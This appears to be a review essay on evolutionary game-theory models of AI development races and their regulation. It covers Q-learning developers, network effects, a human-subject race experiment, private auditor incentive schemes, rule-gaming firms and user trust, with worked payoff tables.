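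Fixed thresholds are more plausible for actors with little time or information. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives some of its simulated users such a rule. The user checks a developer's conduct every round until it has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. If a check finds unsafe work, the user goes back to checking every round. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this takes 4.75 checks on average instead of 10.

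A threshold can also be a result of a model rather than an assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained equilibrium, the leading firm races until its capability is a certain distance above safety knowledge, then pauses. The firm chooses that distance by weighing profit against the risk of disaster, so a change in the law could shift it. Two firms with equal capability both pause if they are not too far above safety knowledge, but race if they are further above it. This is the opposite of what a modeller would get by assuming that firms pause when the risk is high.

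### Learning from one's own results

Reinforcement learning requires no knowledge of what others earn. In Q-learning, a common version, an actor keeps an estimate of what each choice is worth and corrects it after every use:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff just received − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The actor usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but it picks at random with a small probability called the exploration rate. More elaborate versions keep separate estimates for different situations, such as a rival's last move, and add to each result a share of what the actor expects to earn later.

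In the example above, an unsafe developer facing safe rivals earns 150 per round in the 30% of races that have no setback and nothing in the rest, an average of 45. A learner sees individual outcomes rather than this average. Suppose it wins when its estimate is correctly at 45. With α = 0.2, the estimate rises to 66, above the 50 it would earn by working safely, and takes two setbacks in a row to fall back below 50. With α = 0.05, one setback is enough. Fast learners therefore overreact to luck, which the race game's imitators cannot do because the model gives them payoffs already averaged over setbacks.

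Bashir and colleagues ran one model under both imitation and Q-learning. A safe product gives a user a payoff of 4. Safe work lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe work is only 0.1, so developers have a reason to be safe only if enough users check on them and leave when they find unsafe work. The researchers asked how much checking could lower a user's payoff before developers stopped working safely.

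Under the replicator equation, the infinite-population version of imitation, safety already rises and collapses in cycles when checking costs 0.5. When it costs 1, users stop checking, developers take advantage, and users then abandon the technology. With Q-learners that have a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 1%, enough users keep checking at a cost of 1 to deter unsafe work, and safety collapses only when the cost reaches 2.

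But the settings of the learning rule mattered as much as the choice between rules. With 10% exploration, 56% of developers still worked safely at a cost of 2. With faster learning and only 0.1% exploration, all of them were unsafe once the cost reached 1, much as under imitation. Exploration helps here because users who choose at random sometimes choose to check, so developers never face a population that trusts them completely. In the race game, random changes have the opposite effect and tip a safe population into unsafe work, so a modeller can't assume that adding noise makes developers more cautious.

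Q-learners can also reach outcomes that simple imitators would not. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes work on pairs of Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma. The learners cooperate most when they revise their estimates slowly and care about future payoffs, and they usually defect if they are short-sighted or forget quickly. The model cannot establish which kind of learner AI developers resemble.

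### Developers in unequal networks

In the models described so far, any developer can race against and copy any other. Real companies compete only in some markets, though a few compete in almost all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) put the race game on networks, where a developer races against and copies only its neighbours. They kept the two unconditional strategies and set β to 1.

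Results on a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, hardly differed from those in a fully mixed population. Scale-free networks, in which most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many, made unsafe work much less common in the dilemma zone of the short race. This effect, found in networks of 1,000 developers with an average of four links each, was especially strong where risks were fairly high and where a developer's neighbours tended to be linked to each other. The networks did not reduce unsafe work at the low-risk end of the zone.

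A likely reason is that neighbours copy a hub's strategy, which then changes the hub's own earnings. For example, when p is 0.5, a hub with 50 links that works unsafely among safe neighbours earns 3,750 per round. This is far more than any neighbour with four links earns, so the neighbours copy it. Once they are all unsafe, the hub's earnings fall to 1,875, whereas a safe hub whose neighbours copy it ends up with 2,500. Safe hubs can therefore come to earn more than unsafe ones, and their strategy can spread through the rest of the network.

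Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers always work safely, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In the short race, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe work across the network. In the long race, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone work safely, even where developers would have earned more by taking risks. Converting 10% of a fully mixed population had very little effect on the other developers.

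Concentrating on a few central companies looks like a good policy for a regulator with a small budget if developers copy the biggest earner, but it probably won't work if they copy whoever earns most per market. The hub in the example attracts imitators because the model adds up its earnings from all 50 races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of unequal networks almost vanished. The policy is also less useful at the frontier of AI, where a few large companies all compete with one another, so the network is close to fully mixed.

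Experiments with people give another reason for doubt. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) note in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* that the results of network models depend heavily on the kind of network and the rule for changing strategy, which is why they tested one with human players. According to *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues later had people play the prisoner's dilemma on grids and unequal networks, and concluded that unequal networks did not favour cooperation. These experiments were not AI races, but they tested the same idea, that well-connected players can lead the rest towards cooperation.

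### What people do instead of the model's rules

The evidence that people imitate success is mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which imitation could account for about 62% of strategic choices. They also cite more recent work in which people responded to what others did rather than what they earned. This seems a serious problem for models of AI companies, since a company can see a rival's releases but usually can't see how much the rival gained by skipping a test.

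*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* gives the imitation rule more support. The further players trailed the best player using the other strategy, the more likely they were to switch, much as the formula implies. But players also switched when all their neighbours were using the same strategy as they were, so they had nobody to copy. These random changes became less frequent over time but remained common. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* points out that much of the theory concentrates on cases where new strategies appear only rarely. The share of time spent in uniform populations is a poor guide if random changes are so common that the population is never uniform.

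### The race with human players

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, published in July 2026, tests rules for behaviour within a race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. The participants' average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa. Each pair played one race for a prize worth £2. After every round, participants saw both players' moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

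From the second round on, participants chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference between the 10% group and each of the others is only just statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after behaviour in the other two groups did not match their predictions.

The 56% in the highest-risk group is striking because two players who always worked safely could expect 59 units each, while two who never did could expect 6.8. Yet best response can partly explain why the groups at 60% and 90% behaved alike. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that if players can only always work safely or never do, mutual safety and mutual risk-taking are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%. Both groups fall in that range, so a player's best choice depends on the rival.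 Under imitation with rare changes, the groups should differ, because with the same payoffs safe work becomes risk-dominant at about 66%.

The estimated effect of a rival's unsafe move depends on the statistical method. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by 80 to 90% after such a move. The pre-registered method, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to risk throughout, gives a rise of about 33%, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players would have taken risks anyway.

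The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, and this effect also depended on the participant's own last move. When both players had just worked safely, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter in the analysis that accounts for first-round choices. Participants who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. This would fit people who take risks to get ahead and keep going when it works, as well as people who take risks to catch up.

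### A small set of conditional strategies

To reproduce these results, Fernández Domingos and Han used four strategies. Two are unconditional, and two copy the rival's previous move. One of the copying strategies is the race game's matcher, which starts safely, while the other starts unsafely. They simulated 10,000 races for each pairing that involved a copying strategy, then let the four strategies compete in a population of imitators.

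When payoffs strongly influence imitation, always-unsafe players dominate below a maximum risk of about 20%, copiers that start unsafely dominate from there to about 60%, and matchers dominate above that. Matchers do well at a maximum risk of 90% partly because of a quirk in the rules. Against an always-unsafe rival, a matcher falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it never wins and never risks a setback. It keeps about 17 units from the individual rounds, while an always-unsafe player in its place would expect 6.8. A real AI company doing unsafe work half a step behind its rival would be unlikely to avoid the risk entirely.

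In that version of the model, unsafe work falls to almost nothing once matchers dominate, but the participants did not behave that way. The model comes close to the data only with β at 0.01 and random changes 5% of the time, and all four strategies survive at those settings. The fit is weak support for the strategies, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose them after seeing the results and then matched the model to just three numbers, one for each risk level. They also saw hints in their data of a rule under which a player turns to unsafe work after falling far enough behind, but left it out because it would have made the model harder to solve.

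The experiment is better evidence for conditional, noisy behaviour than for any particular formula. It supports including matchers and counts against models in which every developer sticks to one approach. It can't test whether developers copy successful strategies from one race to the next, because each participant played only once and saw only one rival. The mixture of strategies may also be particular to people, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same race behave more extremely.

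The participants should not be treated as small AI companies. A company has lawyers, investors and staff who may object, and it can change course after seeing how a product does. The participants had no second race in which to use what they had learned, so their choices show first reactions better than settled habits. The experiment also left out harm to people outside the race, which is the main reason for regulating AI developers.

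Participants' appetite for risk did not predict how they raced in the experiment, and many took risks anyway. This undermines the common shortcut of explaining a reckless industry by assuming reckless people. The experiment could overstate or understate how closely companies track the level of danger. Companies can employ people to study the risk, which might make them more responsive than the participants were. But the participants saw the exact level of risk on their screens in every round, which no AI company can do.

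## Regulators: inspection, rewards and enforcement

The regulator in the race game catches each unsafe round with a fixed probability q, regardless of what inspections cost or how developers respond. This keeps the algebra simple, but a real inspectorate has a budget and a reputation, and its staff may lose interest if they never find anything. In a model where the regulator has its own payoffs, a policy can fail because the regulator has no reason to enforce it.

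### Regulators with costs of their own

Suppose a company gains 2 by skipping safety tests but pays a fine of 10 if the regulator visits when it has skipped them. The regulator loses 1 by visiting and 4, through public embarrassment, by missing a violation. If the company always tested, the regulator would stop visiting, and if the regulator never visited, the company would stop testing. In the only equilibrium, the regulator visits at random 20% of the time, which makes the expected fine equal to the company's gain, and the company skips tests at random 25% of the time, which makes the regulator's expected loss from not visiting equal to its loss from visiting. Doubling the fine halves the visits to 10% and leaves violations at 25%. A model with a fixed inspection rate would not show this, because the regulator could not respond by inspecting less.

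Regulators in evolutionary models also respond to costs. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), government regulators stop overseeing AI companies once oversight costs pass a threshold. They are more inclined to act when they would lose more reputation by failing to regulate. The companies' market returns have no effect on the share of regulators that act, which is a weakness if high returns tempt companies to cut corners.

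Some other models let users see the regulator's record before they decide whether to trust an AI system, as in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). Others give the regulator a series of increasingly severe sanctions, as Dave and colleagues do.

### Regulatory markets

Inspecting advanced AI takes expertise that governments often lack. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private firms supply it. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Governments would audit their results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that let standards slip.

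Hadfield and Clark's main example is red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A government worried about biological weapons would require every developer of a leading model to hire a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. A panel of experts would license companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The panel would start with that general principle and add more specific measures as it learned what good testing looks like.

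The proposal has begun to influence legislation. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A similar bill failed in California. The essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. It favours compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money.

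Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at the AI company Anthropic) recognise this danger and would contain it by threatening regulators with the loss of their licences. They argue that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. But the government would still need a way to tell good regulators from bad ones.

### A race with private auditors

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) add such a market to the race game to find out how a government should pay private regulators whose quality it can't observe. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) calls these regulators auditors. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must work with an auditor. The government sets the auditors' pay but is not an actor in the simulation.

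Auditors move first, choosing between high and low quality. A high-quality auditor invests in the tools and staff needed to evaluate the newest systems, and in the main runs it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. It loses 1 unit of payoff for each company it audits. A low-quality auditor catches no unsafe companies and breaks even. Auditors therefore choose low quality unless they have a better incentive. A flat payment to all auditors would not change this because it would raise both payoffs equally.

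Companies see the quality of their auditor and then race. Some always work safely, some never do, and conditional companies work safely only under a high-quality auditor. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe company, so it has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

Unlike the fines in the race game, slowing a company down can deter it in a short race, because speed is what wins the prize. With a prize worth 100 per round, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60% risk of a setback, which is inside the dilemma zone, the payoffs per round are roughly these:

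| Auditor | Company | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| High quality | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| High quality | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

A company earns more by being unsafe under a low-quality auditor and safe under a high-quality one, whatever its rival does. Bova and colleagues' printed formulas leave the speed advantage out of one payoff. Using the formulas as printed would lower 60 to 40 and 44 to 36, but imitation would favour the same strategies.

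### Paying for violations found

The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. This looks efficient, since only good auditors can earn it and the government pays nothing when there is nothing to find. Bova and colleagues compare it with a "vigilant" incentive, which pays every auditor but takes the money back from those that miss a violation. With a payment of 1.2, an auditor earns:

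| Companies | High quality, bounty | Low quality, bounty | High quality, vigilant | Low quality, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When auditors receive a bounty for finding violations, investing in high-quality audits is never profitable. An auditor that looks ahead knows that companies will behave safely if it invests, leaving it no violations to find and no bounty to collect. A bigger bounty does not help, because the auditor would still collect nothing. In the simulation, auditors stop investing in quality, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

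The bounty in these runs is also small. Even if every company were unsafe, a high-quality auditor would need more than 1.67 per catch to break even. Bova et al. state that spending more on bounties would not reduce the risk. This is right for auditors that look ahead, but the auditors in the simulation imitate one another, so a large enough bounty might draw them into high-quality auditing while violations were common. They might then leave once companies had adapted. The resulting waves of enforcement would be better than no enforcement.

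Some arrangements work like bounties even when the government pays nothing. For example, auditors would face the same problem if they won business through a reputation for exposing unsafe companies. Bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, are different because the company offers the reward itself and normally suffers no penalty for the flaw.

### Paying unless a violation was missed

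The vigilant incentive succeeds for the same reason that the bounty fails. Conditional companies are safe under a high-quality auditor, which therefore has no violations to miss and keeps its payment. They are unsafe under a low-quality auditor, which misses the violations and loses the payment. Let g be the payment, r_h and r_l the net profits of high- and low-quality auditors before it, and p_l the low-quality auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. High quality pays better if

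r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l², or g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

The square presumably reflects a race between two unsafe companies, both of which the auditor must catch to keep its money. In the main runs, low-quality auditors catch no unsafe companies (p_l = 0), so the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of quality. If they caught half, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

The payment works only if high-quality auditors catch enough violations to change what companies do, and if companies can tell how good their auditor is. When companies are always safe, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe work can return. When companies are always unsafe, high-quality auditors lose money again, which slows the recovery. Many, but not all, auditors in the dilemma zone therefore end up high-quality. A larger payment would make high-quality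 auditing worthwhile even when companies are always unsafe. The formula for that case requires a payment above 2.8, although Bova et al. report the effect at 2.

In Bova et al.'s model, cutting the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but cutting the number of companies to ten weakened the incentive. This is a concern for the most advanced AI, which only a few companies develop. Hadfield and Clark raise a separate problem, that two or three companies may not provide enough work to keep several regulators competing. Bova et al. also tried mixing the two incentives, but high-quality auditing collapsed when bounties made up 20% of the payment.

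### Who would discover a missed violation?

In this model, the government discovers every violation that an auditor misses, at no cost. Bova and colleagues say the government would have to monitor companies independently to do this, but no actor in the simulation does this monitoring.

Suppose instead that the government discovers a missed violation with probability d. A low-quality auditor then keeps its payment more often, and the condition becomes

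g > (r_l − r_h)/(d(1 − p_l²)).

If p_l is zero and an audit costs 1, the payment must exceed 2 when the government discovers half of missed violations and 10 when it discovers a tenth. If the government re-examined one company in ten itself and was as good as a high-quality auditor, it would discover 6% of missed violations and would have to pay more than 16.7 per audit.

A penalty for negligent auditors would reduce the payment needed. Bova et al. find that a large penalty drives out low-quality auditing except where the risk is very low. But high-quality auditors also miss things, and they might leave the market if they expected the government to mistake bad luck for negligence.

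Some violations are noticed without an audit. Customers notice fraudulent transactions, and untested self-driving cars crash more often. But if a company skipped testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, the violation might go unnoticed for years or until an attack, when taking back the auditor's fee would do little good. When auditing works, there are also few incidents from which the government could learn whether auditors are still effective.

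AI companies began to embed outside evaluators in late 2026, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and in OpenAI's announcement a month later. These evaluators fit neither incentive scheme, for three reasons. The companies choose them, and no government payment depends on what they miss. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the nonprofit evaluator METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

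### Private auditors or a government inspectorate

Bova and colleagues also compare the auditors with a government that inspects companies directly and catches the same share of unsafe ones (60%). The government does better in the dilemma zone, where it deters all unsafe work. But it slows companies down in the innovation zone, where risk-taking raises their average earnings. Private auditors mostly don't invest in quality there, because they can't deter companies and would lose their payments. Bova and colleagues conclude that private auditors handle uncertainty about the level of risk much better, but see private auditing as an addition to government monitoring.

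This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated government inspects with the same intensity everywhere, even when the model counts inspection as harmful. The second is that the race game measures payoffs per round, which is the only reason the innovation zone exists. Without that zone, most of the case against the government inspectorate would disappear. Harm to outsiders also weakens that case. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once such harm is large enough, and they give a fifth of the benefit of having the technology early as an example of large harm.

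### Firms that learn where the line is

In these models, an unsafe company is clearly unsafe, and the only uncertainty is whether someone catches it. Many real rules set a threshold that a firm can barely meet and still comply. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires a generative AI system to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A developer can run such a test itself to find the minimum it must do to pass.

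In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulates what happens when rules become easier for computers to read and check. The model has 80 firms, each with a conduct risk that measures how dangerous its behaviour really is. The legal limit starts at 0.58. Firms choose among seven strategies that differ in cost, harm and how close to the limit the firm aims. Firms using ordinary compliance aim 0.12 below the limit, at a cost of 0.145. Those using the "aggressive edge" strategy aim only 0.008 below it, at a cost of 0.042, and openly noncompliant firms aim 0.03 above it, at a cost of 0.018.

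The firms use Q-learning, based on their profits after penalties and reputational damage, and copy each other's profitable strategies. Many end up close to the limit because the cheap strategies are there, even though no firm is programmed to look for it.

The regulator sees a noisy score instead of a firm's true conduct, so the model measures both. Conduct boundary mass is the share of firms whose true risk is no more than 0.045 below the limit, and signal boundary mass is the share whose score falls in the corresponding band. Keeping them apart matters because a more accurate score can make firms appear to move towards the limit when they have not. He ran each policy 30 times for 240 periods and averaged the last 30% of each run:

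| Rules | Conduct near the limit | Scores near the limit | Consumer harm | Firms over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Machine-readable, regularly updated | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Machine-readable, learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Machine-readable, anti-gaming | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

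The rise in conduct boundary mass from 0.367 to 0.411 means that about 33 of the 80 firms are just inside the limit, up from 29. Consumer harm is an index with no real-world unit such as injuries or money, so its values can be compared only within the model. The model assigns the strategies harm values from 0.03 for the most careful to 0.265 for open noncompliance.

A regulator that updated the limit and the audit rate in response to harm cut the harm index from 0.202 to 0.194, or about 4%, but had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed near the limit. Many firms moved when the limit did. A regulator that chose its actions by Q-learning did better on both measures, but it changed the rules far more often than any other regulator, which would burden firms trying to comply.

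The anti-gaming design adds a random element that makes audits less predictable and a "guardrail" that lets the regulator intervene when a firm seems to be causing harm, even if its score is within the limit. The design cut conduct boundary mass by 0.032, or between two and three firms, and harm by 0.025, or about 12%. Most of the reduction in harm came from the guardrail. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random element and 0.197 without the guardrail. When the regulator used neither and instead raised the audit rate by a third, harm was 0.196.

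He describes the design as budget-neutral because it does not increase the expected number of audits. But it more than doubles the rate of interventions, from 4.1% to 9.8%, and the extra interventions would cost money. It also reduces harm only to about its level under ambiguous, fixed rules. These results don't justify vague laws, because the reported outcomes leave out the main advantages of machine-readable rules, such as cheaper compliance checks.

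A clear minimum safety standard can also lead a careful company to make its system less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the minimum is below the level of safety the first company would have chosen without regulation, that company may do only what the minimum requires.

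### Which results He built in

All the data are synthetic. Each of the 2.88 million rows in He's dataset records one simulated firm in one period, and the strategies' costs and harms are design choices, not estimates from any industry. The paper's significance tests show that the differences are larger than chance variation between runs would explain, but the tests are not evidence about real firms.

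The rise in signal boundary mass follows largely from how the model defines machine-readable rules. The definition gives these rules less noisy scores, so firms near the limit more often receive scores near it.

The rise in conduct boundary mass is less automatic, but it also depends on what He included in "machine-readable". In the simulation, such rules make scores more accurate, let firms adjust faster, make enforcement easier to observe, help strategies spread by imitation and change how much harm loopholes do. When He made only the scores more accurate, conduct boundary mass was 0.376, compared with 0.413 with all these changes in the same set of runs. Accuracy alone accounts for perhaps a fifth of the increase over ambiguous rules. The rest depends on whether real firms would adjust and copy faster under machine-readable rules, which is plausible but can't be shown by the simulation.

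The gap also depends on how wide a band counts as "near the limit". When the band widens from 0.045 to 0.08, the gap shrinks from 0.045 to 0.012 and the reduction from the anti-gaming design disappears.

Besides staying just within the limit, firms often exceed it. Under fixed machine-readable rules, 27% of firms are over the limit in an average period, while the regulator detects only about 4%. Open noncompliance is among the firms' most common strategies late in the runs, even in a variant with high penalties.

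### Politics, borders, courts and capture

Simulated regulators seldom face political pressure. The reputation loss in the misinformation model is a rough substitute, but it pushes only towards more regulation. Hadfield and Clark describe pressure in both directions. Governments may underfund oversight, as happened at the US aviation regulator before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, or they may respond to an accident by taking detailed decisions away from the private regulators they licensed.

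Most of these models also cover only one jurisdiction. Bova and colleagues assume that high-quality auditors affect all companies equally, which would not hold if some companies operated from a country with laxer auditors. Hadfield and Clark say that one private regulator could hold licences in several countries, which would spare companies a separate regime in each. Bova and colleagues doubt that large economies would enforce commitments that put them behind their rivals.

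He leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay. The simulated regulator can change a limit without waiting for anyone, but a real company could challenge the change and perhaps keep operating under the old limit meanwhile. The guardrail would be especially open to challenge because it lets the regulator act against a firm that has followed the letter of the rule. He recommends that regulators give notice and reasons and allow a review, which would take time that the simulation does not include.

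Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, may be the most serious omission. Bova and colleagues do not model it, but their payoffs suggest how strong the temptation could be. With a vigilant payment of 1.2, an auditor facing conditional companies gains only 0.2 by choosing high quality. A company whose rivals work safely earns 60 per round if it is unsafe and unchecked, and 49 if it is safe. If the two sets of payoffs are in the same units, the company could offer its auditor up to 11 to ignore unsafe work, and the government would have to pay more than 12 to outbid it. Bova and colleagues argue that a company would find it hard to corrupt most of a large and varied group of auditors. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, though, companies choose their own regulator, so a company would need to find only one willing to ignore unsafe work.

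## The public: users, trust and the media

A private regulator that ignores unsafe work does well as long as AI companies are its only customers. It would do worse if the public knew which regulators were lenient and avoided the products they approved. Several evolutionary models include this kind of pressure. In nearly all of them, the public consists of users who either adopt an AI product or refuse it, and refusing is usually the only way they can influence anyone. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance*, for example, users adopt or ignore AI-generated information.

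### A game with users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a game with three populations. Users adopt AI or refuse it, developers work safely or unsafely, and regulators either enforce safety rules or avoid the cost of enforcing them. Each encounter involves one actor from each population.

In the main runs, adoption is worth 4 to the developer and 4 to the regulator, whose funding depends on people using AI. A safe product is worth 4 to the user. Safe work costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish an unsafe developer, who then loses 1.5. Alalawi and colleagues vary how much an unsafe product is worth to the user. If it does some harm, worth −0.8, the payoffs when the user adopts are:

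| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | −0.8 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose the 0.5 they spent, and everyone else gets nothing.

Each population follows the imitation rule separately, so users copy only users, developers only developers and regulators only regulators.

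A lax regulator always earns more than an enforcing one here. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, developers stop paying for safety, and users stop adopting the product. A heavier fine would not help because no regulator would impose it. If an unsafe product were worth slightly more than nothing to users, they would adopt it anyway and the industry would stay unsafe.

### Paying regulators to catch unsafe developers

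One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. This resembles the bounty for private auditors and has a similar weakness. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and every user adopts, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from working safely only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Alalawi and colleagues find that the shares of enforcing regulators and safe developers rise and fall in a cycle, because successful enforcement soon leaves regulators too few unsafe developers to catch.

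Their equations imply that a third of developers are unsafe on average over a cycle. Raising the net reward from 1.5 to 5 would cut this to one in ten, but no reward would eliminate unsafe work entirely. A bigger fine would only reduce enforcement, as in the earlier example of the regulator that visits at random.

A regulator also receives a reward only when somebody has already adopted the unsafe product. In the simulations of finite populations, users never came to adopt AI if unsafe versions harmed them, even when the rewards were large.

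### Users who look at the regulator's record

The other remedy, which needs no reward, is to let users learn the regulator's record before they decide whether to adopt. They adopt only if the record is good, so a lax regulator gets no funding, while an enforcing one earns 3.5 if the developer is safe and 3 if it is not. Regulators therefore enforce. Under enforcement, a developer earns 3.5 from safe work and 2.5 from unsafe work, so developers work safely and users get the full 4. Once all three populations reach this state, no actor gains by changing alone.

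But enforcement has to cost less than the 4 that a regulator gains from adoption. If it costs 5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing even when every developer is safe. Discerning users can then be worse off than careless ones. When an unsafe product is still worth 0.8 to users, careless users adopt it and get 0.8, while discerning users see that the regulator is lax, don't adopt, and get nothing. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, since testing it takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power. They suggest that governments build their own capacity to assess AI and subsidise promising evaluators.

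The title of the paper calls discerning users "vital", but users in this version of the game either look at the record or refuse, and none trust blindly. If blind users are added to the payoffs above, and all developers are safe, a regulator does better by enforcing as long as the share of users who look at the record is larger than the cost of enforcement divided by 4. That threshold is one user in eight when the cost is 0.5, and half of users when it is 2. So a minority can protect everyone if the cost is low. But that minority may not last, because looking at the record brings a user no benefit when every regulator enforces, and nothing in the model stops the habit from dying out.

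### Trust as checking less often

Bashir and colleagues study that difficulty. They define trust as checking less often, which separates it from the decision to adopt, and in their model checking reduces the user's payoff. A user deals with the same developer for ten rounds and follows one of five strategies. One is the rule described earlier, under which a user checks less after three safe rounds. A distrustful user instead stops using the product after an unsafe round, and after three unsafe rounds checks only a quarter of the time whether the developer has improved.

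With their main settings and a cost of 0.5 per check, the average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | User earns from a safe developer | User earns from an unsafe developer | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Checks every round | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three unsafe rounds | 3.5 | −0.32 | 0.39 |
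| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safe developer earns 3.5 from every user who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds. When everyone is willing to adopt, a safe developer earns more if at least about 11% of users check.

Those users protect all the others, but checking lowers only their own payoff. When developers are safe, a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4 and the most trusting of the checkers gets 3.76, so users who copy more successful users gradually stop checking. Once too few checkers are left, developers gain 0.4 per round by becoming unsafe, and each fully trusting user loses 4.8. Full trust thus lets developers shift risk onto users. Bashir and colleagues warn that companies could shift ever more risk in this way, which goes a little beyond the model, where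 an unsafe product always does the same amount of harm.

The model has three stable long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, adopt unsafe AI, or adopt safe AI. The second is stable only if the unsafe product still leaves users better off than no product and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. The third is stable whenever the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. Adding trust-based strategies doesn't change these outcomes, but it affects which one the population reaches. In finite populations, these strategies became the most common when a check cost no more than about 0.2, or 5% of the value of a safe product, and they raised adoption even when checking cost more.

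Bashir and colleagues' conclusion that regulation alone is not enough is only partly right in their own model. A penalty above 0.5 keeps developers making safe products even if every user trusts them completely. But it can't bring back users who have already given up on AI, since universal refusal is also stable if unsafe products are harmful. The model also applies the penalty to every unsafe product in use, which assumes that someone other than the users checks them all at no cost.

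### Reporting on developers and on regulators

More people follow the news than would read a regulator's inspection reports. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists and other opinion leaders, as a fourth population. A commentator can investigate at a cost and always be right, or guess for free and be wrong with some probability. Users either follow the commentators' recommendations or never adopt the AI system.

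Being right improves a commentator's reputation and being wrong damages it. Investigating pays if

share of users who follow × chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

Commentators have a reason to investigate only if enough users follow them. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, and the gain and the loss are 1 each. If an investigation costs 0.5, it is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the commentators. If it costs 5, the gain and loss would have to total more than 10, even if every user followed them.

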